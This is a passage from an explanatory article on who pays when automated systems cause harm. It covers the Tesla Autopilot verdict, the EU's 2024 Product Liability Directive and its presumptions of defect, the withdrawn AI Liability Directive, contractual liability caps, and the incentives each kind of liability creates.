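| McGee | 67% | about $86 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | about $43 million | $200 million |

McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims, so the verdict required only Tesla to pay. The jury put most of the fault on McGee, as one would expect if he was a moral crumple zone, but Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, far more than its share of the fault alone would have required. Prosecutors in the Uber test car case could not divide responsibility this way, because a criminal court decides only whether each defendant is guilty.

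One verdict is limited evidence of how other juries will treat over-reliance. California juries sided with Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023, and jurors do not explain their reasons. The trial judge refused to overturn the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026, but Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may change. The case is also more relevant to dosing software than to a hiring score, because product liability law mostly concerns physical injury and property damage.

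### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive settles the argument over software by defining it as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk, as an app or as an online service. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones.

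Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning. The directive's preamble gives a machine user's lapse of concentration as an example of foreseeable behaviour, so a maker would struggle to argue that the pharmacist's lapse was unforeseeable.

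Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant can also rely on a presumption by showing that there was likely a defect or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

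The second presumption could apply when a system breaks the AI Act's oversight rules. If a maker ignored automation bias when it designed a high-risk medical system, a patient could argue that the system broke a mandatory safety rule and should therefore be presumed defective. But the duty to design for human oversight does not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so patients injured before then will need another argument.

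The directive also differs from the Florida court in how it treats a careless user. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the third party. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million. The maker may owe less if the injured person was careless, for example if a patient followed a health app's obviously absurd advice.

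In most countries, makers can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. They generally cannot blame a later software update that was under their control.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which are the typical harms of automated decision systems. It would not help the woman whose benefits stopped to recover the missing payments, and it would not help the job applicant with a score of 58.

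The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with some of these cases. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a provider or deployer had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output. The directive would not have created liability without fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

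People with such losses now depend on national negligence law, discrimination law, or the GDPR, which allows compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. In a negligence claim, the woman would usually have to prove that someone's carelessness caused her loss, without the help of the proposed presumption. Even choosing a defendant could be difficult because so many parties were involved.

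### How contracts move the loss

The organisation that a court orders to pay may not be the one that ultimately bears the cost. Suppose a hospital has to pay a patient $3 million for an overdose caused mostly by the software maker's error. The hospital seeks reimbursement from the maker, but the software licence caps the maker's liability at one year's fees, or $200,000. The hospital or its insurer bears the other $2.8 million.

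The patient did not sign the licence, so the cap does not normally limit the patient's direct claim against the maker. But the hospital may have promised to indemnify the maker, or reimburse it for such claims. The EU directive forbids makers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person, but mostly leaves companies free to divide the cost among themselves.

These clauses can discourage the cheapest repair. Suppose a fault will cause $20,000 of harm a year at each of 100 hospitals, and the maker could fix it once for $500,000. The fix would prevent $2 million of harm in its first year, but no single hospital would pay for it, and a maker that has passed its liability to the hospitals has little reason to. Hospitals could bargain for a lower price or a better clause if they knew how often the software failed, but those that bought the Epic Sepsis Model did not know this.

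Requiring the maker to pay for everything would have the opposite drawback, because the hospital would save money by rushing its pharmacists while the maker compensated the patients. Each kind of liability encourages only some checks.

| Ground for liability | Check it encourages | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's negligence | Training and supervising reviewers | Reviewers who had no time to do better |
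| Deployer's own negligence | Testing before purchase and realistic workloads | Errors that were hard to foresee |
| Contract promising a human decision | Real review of each case | Organisations that make no such promise |
| Discrimination law | Comparing results between groups | Errors spread evenly across groups |
| Defective product | Safer designs and default settings | Purely financial losses |

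An insurer could respond to the contract claims by deleting the sentence about physicians instead of giving physicians time to read files. Federal rules separately require a qualified health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical necessity, but many other businesses have no such rule.

All these incentives also weaken when few people sue. Claims Journal reports that applicants often do not know an employer used AI, which may explain why there have been few lawsuits like Mobley's. If only one in 50 injured people claims compensation, an organisation can expect to pay $200 for every $10,000 of harm, so a $300 check that would prevent that harm looks like a waste of money. Class actions help by combining small claims, and regulators' fines can make up some of the remaining difference.
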